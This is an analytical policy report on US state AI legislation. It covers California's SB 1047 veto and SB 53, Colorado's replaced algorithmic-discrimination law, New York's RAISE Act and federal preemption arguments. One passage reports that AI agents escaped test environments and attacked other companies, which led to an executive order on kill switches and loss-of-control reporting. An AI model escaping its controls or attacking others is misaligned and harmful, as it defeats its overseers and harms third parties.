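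None of the 25 was a clear frontier bill. The closest was SB 833, the critical-infrastructure bill from 2025, which deals with serious physical danger but regulates how operators use AI rather than how developers build frontier models. The Assembly committee held SB 833 on the same day it passed SB 947, a bill on automated decisions in employment from the same sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. This fits the displacement claim, since the present-harm bill advanced and the bill closer to catastrophic risk did not. But it is weak evidence, because it is one pair of bills from one senator, and the committee gave no reasons and also held bills on present harms.

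The 2025 hearing is a better test because it included a frontier bill. LAist reported that the committees decided more than 30 bills on technology and AI that day. They advanced one that would require developers of advanced models to assess catastrophic risk, a description that fits SB 53. They also advanced bills on companion chatbots and workplace surveillance, but held others on pricing software and data centers' energy use. SB 1047 had also cleared the fiscal committees in 2024, since it reached the governor. The suspense file stopped neither bill, though it may have changed the text of either.

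### The few people who handle technology bills

The Assembly committee's list prints a pair of initials beside each bill, which appear to be those of the consultant responsible. The initials JS match Jennifer Swenson, a principal consultant. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026) records Wicks, the committee's chair, thanking Swenson at the start of the hearing. Swenson was about to retire after thirty years in the Assembly.

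Seven pairs of initials appear beside the 293 bills, an average of 42 bills per pair. One pair appears beside 70 bills, including nine of the 13 on AI. Those nine deal with companion chatbots, digital replicas, AI agents, AI standards and critical infrastructure. Bills on AI at work and in psychotherapy have different initials, as does the AI working group. If the initials identify consultants, a frontier bill would very likely go to the person who already has the chatbot bills.

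This is the clearest case of the two kinds of bill drawing on the same limited expertise. Even so, 61 of the 70 bills are about subjects other than AI, often crime, courts or privacy. Removing every AI bill would have cut the number of bills this person had by 13 percent. The nine AI bills may take more than their share of time because they are new and technical, but bills on other subjects still account for most of the competition for this person's time.

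Policy committees may be a tighter constraint, because their members hear witnesses and debate the text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard SB 53 in 2025, handled both AB 2023 and a bill on workplace surveillance in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved one chatbot bill, SB 1119, and the privacy committee approved another, on chatbots in toys. Dividing the bills this way reduces each committee's load, but fewer members learn the whole subject.

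Legislators seem to have felt little pressure to combine their chatbot bills. Four bills on companion chatbots reached the August hearings, and the committees passed all four. AI Law Wiki describes two of them, AB 2023 and SB 1119, as companion bills, meaning matching proposals in the two chambers. If hearing time had been very short, leaders could have asked the sponsors to merge some of the bills earlier in the year.

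Wicks, who ran the Assembly's suspense hearing, was working on chatbot bills herself. She sponsored AB 2023, and when her committee passed SB 1119, she asked to become a joint author. A chair who spends her time on chatbots may have less time for a frontier bill, but she may also understand it sooner.

### What California's lower cap did

Most respondents to NCSL's survey said that caps had reduced the number of bills, but their answers don't show whether caps change which bills pass. California recently lowered its cap, which allows a before-and-after comparison, though for only one session. The figures below are Micheli's counts per member, based on 80 members in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate.

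| | Cap, 2023-24 | Bills per member | Cap, 2025-26 | Bills per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 50 | 41.1 | 35 | 34.2 |
| Senate | 40 | 38.3 | 35 | 35.3 |

The new cap reduced introductions. They fell by 17 percent in the Assembly, where the cap came down further, and by 8 percent in the Senate. The average member now uses almost the whole allowance. The two chambers introduced 4,148 bills in 2025-26, close to the 4,200 that 120 members could have introduced at 35 each. The Senate's average is slightly above the cap because committee bills don't count towards it and the Rules Committee can grant exceptions.

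Most of the reduction came in the second year. Legislators introduced 2,350 bills in 2025, close to the 2,369 of 2021, but only 1,798 in 2026, the lowest in twenty years. They seem to have used their bill allowances freely in the first year and had fewer bills left for the second. Introductions always fall in the second year, but the 23 percent drop was the steepest since 2008.

The fiscal committees' workload did not fall under the new caps. In August 2024, under the old caps, they had 830 bills on suspense, according to CalMatters, and held about a third. Two years later they had 854 and held 27 percent. The Assembly committee's file also grew, from 261 bills in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), to 293 in August 2026. Legislators may have responded to the cap by giving up bills that would have failed earlier anyway, as supporters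 of caps hope. The lower share of held bills fits that explanation, but the committees may also have been more lenient in 2026.

California legislators probably did not give up AI bills in general to stay under the lower cap. Judging by their bill numbers, 18 of the 25 AI measures in the August 2026 hearings were introduced that year, when members had the fewest places left. Adding six bills on data centers brings the total to 31, about the same as the "more than 30" that LAist counted in 2025 using a broader definition that included social media.

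Legislators may still have given up frontier bills in particular, which a list of introduced bills can't show. The August lists do show which bills two prominent sponsors were carrying. Senator Steve Padilla had 14 bills before the Assembly committee, including four on AI, all about chatbots or AI in psychotherapy. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had eight, on subjects such as plug-in solar panels, masks for law enforcement and a bond for science research. None of the eight was about AI, so if Wiener set aside a second frontier bill to make room for them, he did not do it for bills on present AI harms.

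## When narrower laws stand in for a frontier law

According to the substitution argument, a governor or legislature passes several narrow AI laws, takes credit for acting on AI, and drops or weakens the frontier bill. SB 1047, the best-known frontier bill to fail, passed the California legislature in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, so crowded committees cannot explain its failure. If the 18 other AI bills he signed that September hurt SB 1047, they did so by making it easier for him to veto.

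The argument depends on how much blame a governor would face for a veto. Suppose V is the criticism the governor would get for vetoing the bill and doing nothing about AI, and S is the drawbacks of signing it, including trouble with the industry and whatever damage the governor thinks the bill would do. The governor vetoes the bill if S is greater than V. Narrow laws reduce the criticism by some amount d, because the governor can point to them as action on AI. They therefore change the decision only when S lies between V − d and V. A governor who strongly supports or opposes the bill would make the same decision without them. So a governor can cite narrow laws to defend a veto that would have happened anyway.

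### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have applied to makers of large models, particularly those that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California takes another crack at regulating AI*. According to a summary by California Assembly committee staff, before training a model a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer would also have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. The shutdown duty would have covered only models a company directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained.

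From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Under the California Legislature's text, the developer would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the attorney general on request, but the public would have had no right to see it. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and exposed developers to clearer legal liability if their technology caused harm. Several of the largest AI companies fought it fiercely, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters story.

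### The veto and the list of signed bills

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. The bill selected them by the cost and computing power of their training, but he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Senator Wiener, the bill's author, that a law was needed, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress.

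Newsom mentioned other AI bills twice in the message. Near the start, he praised "several thoughtful proposals" on current risks such as deepfakes and threats to privacy. Near the end, he said he had signed "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. He used them as examples of evidence-based policy, which he thought SB 1047 was not. He did not say that they made SB 1047 unnecessary.

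His office gave the signed bills more emphasis. Its press release from the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), called them the most comprehensive package on generative AI in the country and described SB 1047 as "one of several GenAI bills considered this year". The release gives the total signed as 17 but lists 18, the same number as in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. It marks 14 of them as previously signed. The office chose to repeat this old news on the day of the veto, as one would expect if the governor wanted to deflect criticism.

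As policy, the 18 laws are a poor replacement for SB 1047. Nine deal with faked images, voices or likenesses in pornography, election material and entertainment. Others cover topics such as AI lessons in schools and insurers' use of AI to review treatment. Only two clearly put new duties on companies because they build AI systems. One requires them to disclose training data, and the other to disclose which content is AI-generated. SB 896 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It has the state's emergency office study how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events, but it doesn't require developers to do anything about the danger.

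The list did not satisfy supporters of SB 1047. In a press release from the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble". The list may have been more persuasive to people who had never heard of the bill.

California's legislature finishes its session at the end of August, and the governor has until the end of September to decide on the last bills. A September veto of one AI bill will therefore nearly always fall within weeks of signatures on others, whatever the reasons for either. This makes the timing weaker evidence than it seems that the decisions are connected.

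### Was it the bill's design?

If Newsom objected only to how SB 1047 worked, we would expect him to be willing to sign a better version. When he vetoed it, he announced that three experts would help lead work on guardrails for AI: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group finished its work in nine months, which suggests it wasn't set up to bury the issue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. It also found that models' ability to reason had improved rapidly since the veto.

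Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office said the law built on the group's recommendations (Governor of California, 2025). He signed a companion-chatbot law the same autumn. So he signed a frontier law even though he again had present-harm bills he could have pointed to instead.

However, SB 53 does not fix the problem Newsom had named. Like the bill he vetoed, it applies to the largest developers, with little regard to how people use their models. It mainly differs in requiring less of those developers. According to California Assembly committee staff, the bill was narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, and lost provisions including a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Newsom's objection in 2024 was therefore probably more to the burden on developers than to the size threshold, which is still a disagreement about the bill's design.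 Industry opposition can explain both the veto and the weaker law, whether or not the deepfake bills had any effect.

This doesn't rule out substitution in 2024. SB 53 was easier to sign than SB 1047, so Newsom's signature in 2025 shows that S had fallen below V − d, but not how big d had been a year earlier. If he was close to signing SB 1047, even a little cover could have changed his decision. He agreed with Wiener about the danger, which might suggest that he was close, but governors often soften a veto with praise.

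### New York's RAISE Act

In a milder form of substitution, the frontier bill passes but loses its stronger parts. New York's RAISE Act lost some of its stronger parts in talks that brought it much closer to SB 53, and Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025.

Hochul signed other AI bills that month, including one that makes advertisers disclose computer-generated performers and another that requires consent for commercial use of a dead person's digital replica. New York had also enacted its companion-chatbot law earlier in the year. She could have cited all of these laws to justify vetoing the RAISE Act, but she did not veto it.

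Legislators could have accepted a weaker RAISE Act in return for Hochul's signature on the two likeness bills. She negotiated in private, so outsiders can't rule this out. But both bills were fairly easy for a governor to sign, so a threat to veto them would have been weak. SB 53, California's frontier law, explains the changes better, because once it passed, companies could ask New York to match it. Text from SB 53 replaced the stricter parts of the RAISE Act; laws on present harms did not.

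### What the two governors signed and vetoed

The table shows the main decisions of both governors on AI bills.

| | Signed | Vetoed or cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom, 2024 | 18 laws, half of them on faked images, voices or likenesses | SB 1047 |
| Newsom, 2025 | SB 53; a companion-chatbot law | LEAD for Kids Act; several bills backed by unions |
| Newsom, 2026 | Audits of chatbots' risks to children; standards for AI auditors; seven of nine bills backed by unions | Two union-backed bills on health care workers |
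| Hochul, 2025 | RAISE Act; a companion-chatbot law; two laws on digital likenesses | Stricter parts of the RAISE Act |
| Hochul, 2026 | Limits on chatbots for under-18s; a ban on toys with AI chatbots | Warnings that AI output may be inaccurate |

Both governors have also vetoed bills on present harms. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that New York's legislature passed the bill on inaccurate output almost unanimously, and that trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Hochul vetoed it, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored context and might violate free-speech protections. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. In these few cases, broad bills that industry opposed were at risk of a veto whether they dealt with present or future harm.

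*AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Hochul signed the ban on chatbot toys within days of that veto and promised more AI regulation. This looks like substitution on a smaller scale, since a popular narrow law followed the veto of a broader bill. Neither bill dealt with frontier models.

Governors also have their own reasons to sign present-harm bills. California's unions told Newsom that his decisions on their nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He signed seven of them on the last day he could. Wanting votes is enough to explain this, even if he had no wish to avoid a frontier law. In New York, Hochul was running for re-election when she signed limits on chatbots for children in October. That law bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature and lets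 the attorney general sue (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Audits and kill switches in California in 2026

Newsom's September 2026 decisions on audits look more like substitution. On September 9 he signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. An Illinois law signed that July does require annual audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) noted.

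In the same month, Newsom signed the law that requires chatbot developers to undergo independent audits on children's safety. Audits for catastrophic risk remain optional in California. But Newsom probably had no frontier bill to veto, since none of the AI measures in August's fiscal hearings was clearly a frontier bill.

He also didn't treat the matter as settled. That September, news broke that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Newsom responded on September 18 with the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told state agencies to consult experts and advise him on four changes to the law:

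- placing independent auditors inside frontier developers' labs
- having independent organisations verify the developers' safety documents
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- making companies report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model

Lost Coast Outpost pointed out that SB 1047 had contained some of these ideas. The recommendations that followed in November went further than the bill. Under them, the state would set safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development of AI that designs its own successors.

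In the September order, Newsom cited SB 53 and his laws on children's safety, privacy and consumer protection as proof that "innovation and economic growth are fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". He had also listed narrow laws when he rejected a frontier bill in 2024, but this time he was asking for a stronger frontier law, which is close to the normalisation claim. Politicians cite their past laws to support whatever they are doing at the time, so the lists are weak evidence for either claim.

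The recommendations are not law, and a governor about to leave office can make them at little political risk. By late November Newsom was "ready to go" on a special session but wanted legislative leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Newsom's change of position shows that narrower laws cannot always stand in for a frontier law. The escaped agents raised V, the penalty for doing nothing, and a long list of narrow laws did not offset the increase. Such laws may give politicians cover only until something alarming happens.

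### How to tell substitution from disagreement

Whether narrow bills substituted for a frontier law depends on what the governor would have done without them. The most direct evidence would be a documented change of mind. For example, memos or former aides might reveal that staff planned for Newsom to sign SB 1047 until the deepfake bills reached him, or that they advised him those bills made a veto safe.

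A cleaner comparison would need the same frontier bill to reach the same governor twice, first among many narrow AI bills and then almost alone. If the governor vetoed it the first time and signed it the second, with no new disasters or change in lobbying in between, that would suggest the narrow bills had served as a substitute. A governor who disliked the bill's design would veto it both times. SB 1047 and SB 53 don't allow this comparison because their texts differ and Newsom had many narrow bills in both years.

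Researchers could test part of the argument with a survey. They would tell a random half of a sample of Californians only that the governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and tell the other half about the 18 signed laws as well. If both halves disapproved equally, d would be close to zero among voters and the argument would be much weaker. If the second half disapproved much less, that would show that narrow laws reduce public disapproval of a veto, though a governor might still have vetoed the bill without them.

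California may provide another test in 2027 if a bill based on the November recommendations reaches Becerra. If he vetoes it over its design, he should be able to name the changes he wants and then sign a bill that makes them. If he finds a new objection to each revision while signing more narrow AI laws, substitution better explains his vetoes.

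## The backlash against algorithmic-discrimination laws

A list of narrow AI laws may help a governor justify a veto. A broad law that goes badly could also hurt frontier bills by putting legislators off AI regulation in general. This would be Kingdon's spillover in reverse, as the coalition that opposed the law would go on to oppose other AI bills. Colorado is the best place to look for this. Its legislature passed the country's first broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, argued for two years about how to fix it, and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

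### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, and both chambers had passed it by May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first Senate vote was 23-11. The House, which had the bill for only five days, passed it 41-22.

The law's central rule required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that help make consequential decisions, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the law also listed steps a company could take to be presumed compliant unless someone proved otherwise. For a deployer, these included running a risk management programme, completing an impact assessment (a study of the harm a system might do) and reviewing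 each system every year. They also included telling people about the system's role in a decision, letting them correct wrong data, and offering an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Developers had to supply the information deployers needed for their assessments.

To be sure of meeting the standard in Colorado's law, an employer that used software to rank job applicants would have had to study whether the software was likely to rank women or older people lower, check again every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered discrimination. The law called for these steps from employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state, most of which had never built an AI system, whereas a frontier bill calls for similar steps from a few AI labs.

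Governor Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In a letter to legislators, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked them to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. The Consumer Technology Association had urged a veto, but Workday, which sells software for hiring and payroll, called the law "a critical first step" and hoped other states would align with it, as Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* reported. Within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself had promised to revise the law.

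### Two failed rewrites

Rodriguez introduced the promised revision, SB 25-318, in the last two weeks of the 2025 session. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). Even so, five of the nine witnesses at its committee hearing on May 5 opposed it, four of them for the Colorado Technology Association. Three others wanted amendments, the state's labour federation was neutral, and nobody spoke in favour. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records that Rodriguez then moved to kill his own bill. The committee agreed by 5-2, less than an hour after he had presented it.

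On the same day, Polis, Weiser and several Colorado members of Congress asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. Legislators went home that week without revising or delaying it, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025). The business groups may have opposed the rewrite because they expected a better offer later. Rodriguez came to think so, and by August he believed the people asking for changes wanted "to kill my policy", as he said in Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025).

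Polis called a special session for that August, mainly to deal with the state budget, and put the AI law on the agenda too. Rodriguez objected that the subject would be "distracting" and too "messy" for a short session. Legislators introduced four competing bills. One was a Republican proposal to repeal the law, which a Senate committee rejected 3-2 on the first afternoon, after about ten minutes. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's own bill, according to an analysis of state records that Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* quotes.

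His bill would have reduced the law to a few individual rights. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that wanted to keep those rights, people would have been able to find out when an algorithm was helping to decide about them, get an explanation, and correct wrong data. Talks between unions, consumer groups, technology companies and investors collapsed on August 25. The session couldn't end until legislators settled the AI question, and The Colorado Sun (2025) wrote that it was starting to feel like a hostage situation. Rodriguez gave up and replaced his bill's text with a delay of the law to June 30, 2026. Both chambers passed the delay as their last act on the session's sixth day, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *5 takeaways from Colorado's 2025 special session* (2025).

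The final act only changed a date, but it kept its original title, *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*. CAID, which tracks the state's AI bills, describes it as a disclosure law, which makes Colorado's 2025 record look more productive than it was.

### xAI's lawsuit and the order of April 2026

Polis tried again with a working group of consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts, technology companies and investors. The group began meeting in October 2025 and agreed unanimously on a draft replacement in March 2026. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the 2024 law before any legislator had introduced the draft.

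xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes several constitutional arguments. Its main one is about free speech. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI argued that Colorado was therefore forcing it to make Grok express the state's views on race. It also argued that the law was too vague, that it treated people unequally, and that it regulated work done entirely outside Colorado. The company has no offices there. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

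Three days later, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reproduces, bars Weiser from enforcing the law or opening an investigation over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request the injunction. The state was still taking comments on draft rules in late October, and the docket showed no request by mid-November.

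The order does not decide whether the law is constitutional. Both sides had asked for the pause, and Weiser himself had called the law "really problematic" the previous August. The case therefore put pressure on the legislature without setting a binding precedent for other states.

A ruling for xAI could still affect frontier laws, depending on its grounds. The Justice Department based its case on racial equality, especially the exemption for diversity efforts, and a law about bioweapons and loss of control has no such exemption. But a frontier developer could adapt the arguments about speech, vagueness and out-of-state work to challenge a law that makes it publish safety plans. xAI, itself a frontier developer, would have a weak out-of-state argument in California, where it has its headquarters, and a stronger one in New York or Illinois.

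### What the replacement kept and dropped

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, less than two weeks before the session ended. The Senate passed it 34-1 and the House 57-6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that processes personal data to make decisions about people or to help a person make them.

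| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, yearly review | Expected of deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, in simpler form |
| Notice that software is involved in a decision | Required | Kept |
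| Explanation of a decision that goes against someone | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually with 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

If an employer's software helps reject an applicant, the applicant will now find out that it played a part, get an explanation, and be able to ask a person to reconsider. But under the law, employers are no longer expected to check whether their software rejects women more often than men, and a single applicant can't see that pattern.

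Supporters of the new law deny that this is a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, points out that the category of ADMT is wider than the old one of high-risk AI. Software also no longer has to be a "substantial factor" in a decision to be covered. Its output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the new law removes exemptions for banks and credit unions. The law also stops companies from using contracts to shift the blame for discrimination onto each other, which Goodwin thinks may lead them to test their systems anyway.

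Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by contrast, calls the new law's scope "significantly narrower", partly because the law excludes many routine tools. CAID thought the threshold in the working group's draft was higher than the old law's, but the enacted definition fits Goodwin's reading better. Law firms that sell compliance advice also have a reason to tell clients that a law still affects them.

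The politicians who passed the new law described it in both ways. Rodriguez said that his first law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). His Senate colleagues said the new law balanced consumer protection against the burden on business. Polis signed it together with a law on reviewing state regulations, and talked about lowering the cost of doing business. Axios (2026) reported that the session was good for business lobbyists and that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce claimed to have defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed.

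Colorado's new law may well cover as many decisions as the old one, but it requires much less of the companies that make them. It drops the duties to study risks in advance and manage them, which are the duties most like those in frontier bills. Frontier bills would lose support if legislators elsewhere took this to show that such duties are unworkable. But legislators could conclude only that the duties are too much for an ordinary employer.

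### How much legislative time the subject took

After Colorado's 2024 law passed, bills to change it were before the legislature for about a week in the spring of 2025, six days that August and 11 days in May 2026, or roughly 24 days over three sessions. Colorado's regular sessions last 120 days each. Formal hearings took up little of the 24 days.

Most of the work happened outside the chambers, in two years of negotiation and five months of working-group meetings, and Rodriguez did much of it. He sponsored the original law and all three attempts to change it. He is also the majority leader and controls the Senate's calendar, so the dispute took up the time of one of the few people who decide which other bills get a vote. Each bill he sponsored in a regular session would also normally count toward his limit of five a year.

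There is no sign that this fight displaced a frontier bill. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek 2026), the legislature's own summary of the 2026 session, lists no bill like SB 53. The fight may have discouraged someone from drafting one, but it didn't stop other AI bills. In the session when they repealed the 2024 law, legislators also passed safeguards for minors who use chatbots, restrictions on AI in psychotherapy, and rules on how health insurers use AI to review treatment. Polis signed these but vetoed a ban on using surveillance data to set prices and wages. Colorado's politicians no longer wanted some broad rules on business, but they still passed narrow AI laws easily.

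### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's Democratic-controlled legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill shared much of the structure of Colorado's law, including the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, but was narrower in places. For example, its main duties applied only when AI output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill that March. He argued that it would cause the state to lose jobs and investment, and that existing laws dealt with discrimination and privacy.

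In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, replaced his own bill with a narrower one. HB 1709, which he filed in December 2024, would have imposed duties much like Colorado's. HB 149, which he introduced in March 2025, left out the duty of care and the impact assessments. It forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it says that an unequal effect on a protected group isn't enough to prove intent. An employer whose software unintentionally rejects more women would not break the law. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025.

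Virginia and Texas both acted before Colorado's special session. Colorado's law never took effect, so nobody in either state could point to experience with it, and its critics relied on forecasts. Colorado's budget director, for instance, estimated that the law would cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Governors and bill sponsors in Virginia and Texas also heard from companies in their own states. Industry opposition and Republican doubts about regulating business could explain both outcomes even if Colorado had no influence.

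### Did the backlash reach frontier bills?

Governor Polis helped make Colorado's law an argument against state AI laws as a group. In his signing letter, he asked Congress for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". In *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this plea perhaps the most remarkable part of the letter. A year later, Polis backed a House committee's proposal for a national moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. The moratorium would have blocked frontier laws too. In July 2026, after Colorado's law was no longer in place, a federal proposal against state AI laws still mentioned it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over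 ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

This is real spillover, but the law may not have changed many minds. Polis asked for federal rules on the day he signed it, before any company had tried to comply, so he probably held that view already. The Trump administration wanted to stop state AI laws in general. Colorado's was a convenient target, but the administration could have picked another if that law hadn't existed.

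Companies may have learned more from the backlash than politicians did. In August 2025, Axios called the delay of Colorado's law a clear example of technology lobbying hobbling a state's plans. A company that has seen 150 lobbyists help to wear down one AI law has reason to try the same against a frontier law. That would make the backlash harmful to frontier laws even if no legislator thought about Colorado.

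A governor's decision to reject or weaken a frontier bill because of Colorado would be more direct evidence, but the best-known decisions don't appear to be examples. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after Polis signed SB 24-205, and his veto message did not mention Colorado. When Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, she used text from California's frontier law.

The timing is also evidence against a strong effect. Newsom signed SB 53 about five weeks after Colorado's special session collapsed, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act three months later. Illinois's governor signed a frontier law in July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed its act. During the same period, broad discrimination bills nearly disappeared from state legislatures. If legislators had turned against AI regulation in general, the frontier bills should have had trouble passing too.

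These dates don't rule out a weaker effect. All three frontier laws passed in large states under Democratic control, where a backlash might do least damage, but Colorado's law fell even though Democrats control that state too. The backlash could also have made the frontier laws milder. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the summer of 2025, while Colorado was fighting over its law, but opposition from California's industry is enough to explain that.

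### Did frontier sponsors gain from the contrast?

The troubles of discrimination laws may have helped frontier bills by making them look modest. A sponsor can say that a frontier bill applies only to a handful of very rich companies, which removes many potential opponents. Bankers, a local chamber of commerce and technology firms testified on Colorado's 2025 rewrite. Public schools and colleges worried about what the original law would cost them, but a school district has no comparable reason to fight SB 53.

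Salib and Leicht both draw this kind of contrast, but they are writers rather than bill sponsors, and neither shows that the contrast persuaded a legislator.

The timing of SB 1047 is a problem for this theory. When the bill reached Newsom in September 2024, Colorado's law was already notorious among technology companies, and SB 1047 applied only to the largest developers, yet he vetoed it. SB 53, which succeeded in 2025, required less of those developers. Colorado's law similarly drew two years of opposition while it included risk programmes and impact assessments, then passed almost unanimously once it consisted mainly of notices, explanations and rights to a review. In both states, lighter duties explain the later success at least as well as a narrower target does.

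Illinois fits the contrast theory better. Its law requires more of frontier developers than California's or New York's because it includes annual audits, and it passed in the same year that Colorado dropped impact assessments for a much broader group of companies. Demanding rules may be easier to pass when they apply to very few companies.

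## The patchwork argument and federal preemption

Companies that dislike a state's AI law can fight it in that state's legislature, as they did in Colorado, or ask Congress to override every state's AI laws. Their main argument for an override is that many differing state laws form a patchwork so burdensome that one federal rule should replace them. People who make this argument usually count AI bills of every kind. Congress could therefore override a frontier law because legislators in other states wrote hundreds of bills about chatbots and hiring software, even if none of those bills ever competed with the frontier law for a hearing.

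### A thousand bills

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, pointed out that American legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills in just over four months. The vast majority were state bills. Frazier is a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute.

Frazier and Thierer used New York's RAISE Act to illustrate the burden. The version then before the legislature would have required a yearly third-party audit of each large AI lab. If a handful of states copied it, a lab might need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. RAISE was only one of a thousand bills. They argued that startups and open-source developers would find conflicting rules hardest to follow, and that the United States might lose ground to China. They wanted Congress to override state AI rules, with few exceptions, or at least to pause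 new ones for a "learning period".

They were most troubled by frontier bills such as SB 1047 and bills against algorithmic discrimination such as Colorado's. They praised some other measures, including studies of how government uses AI and a Montana law that protects access to computing power, so the thousand bills in their title include some that they wanted states to pass.

The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with 50 different sets of regulation.

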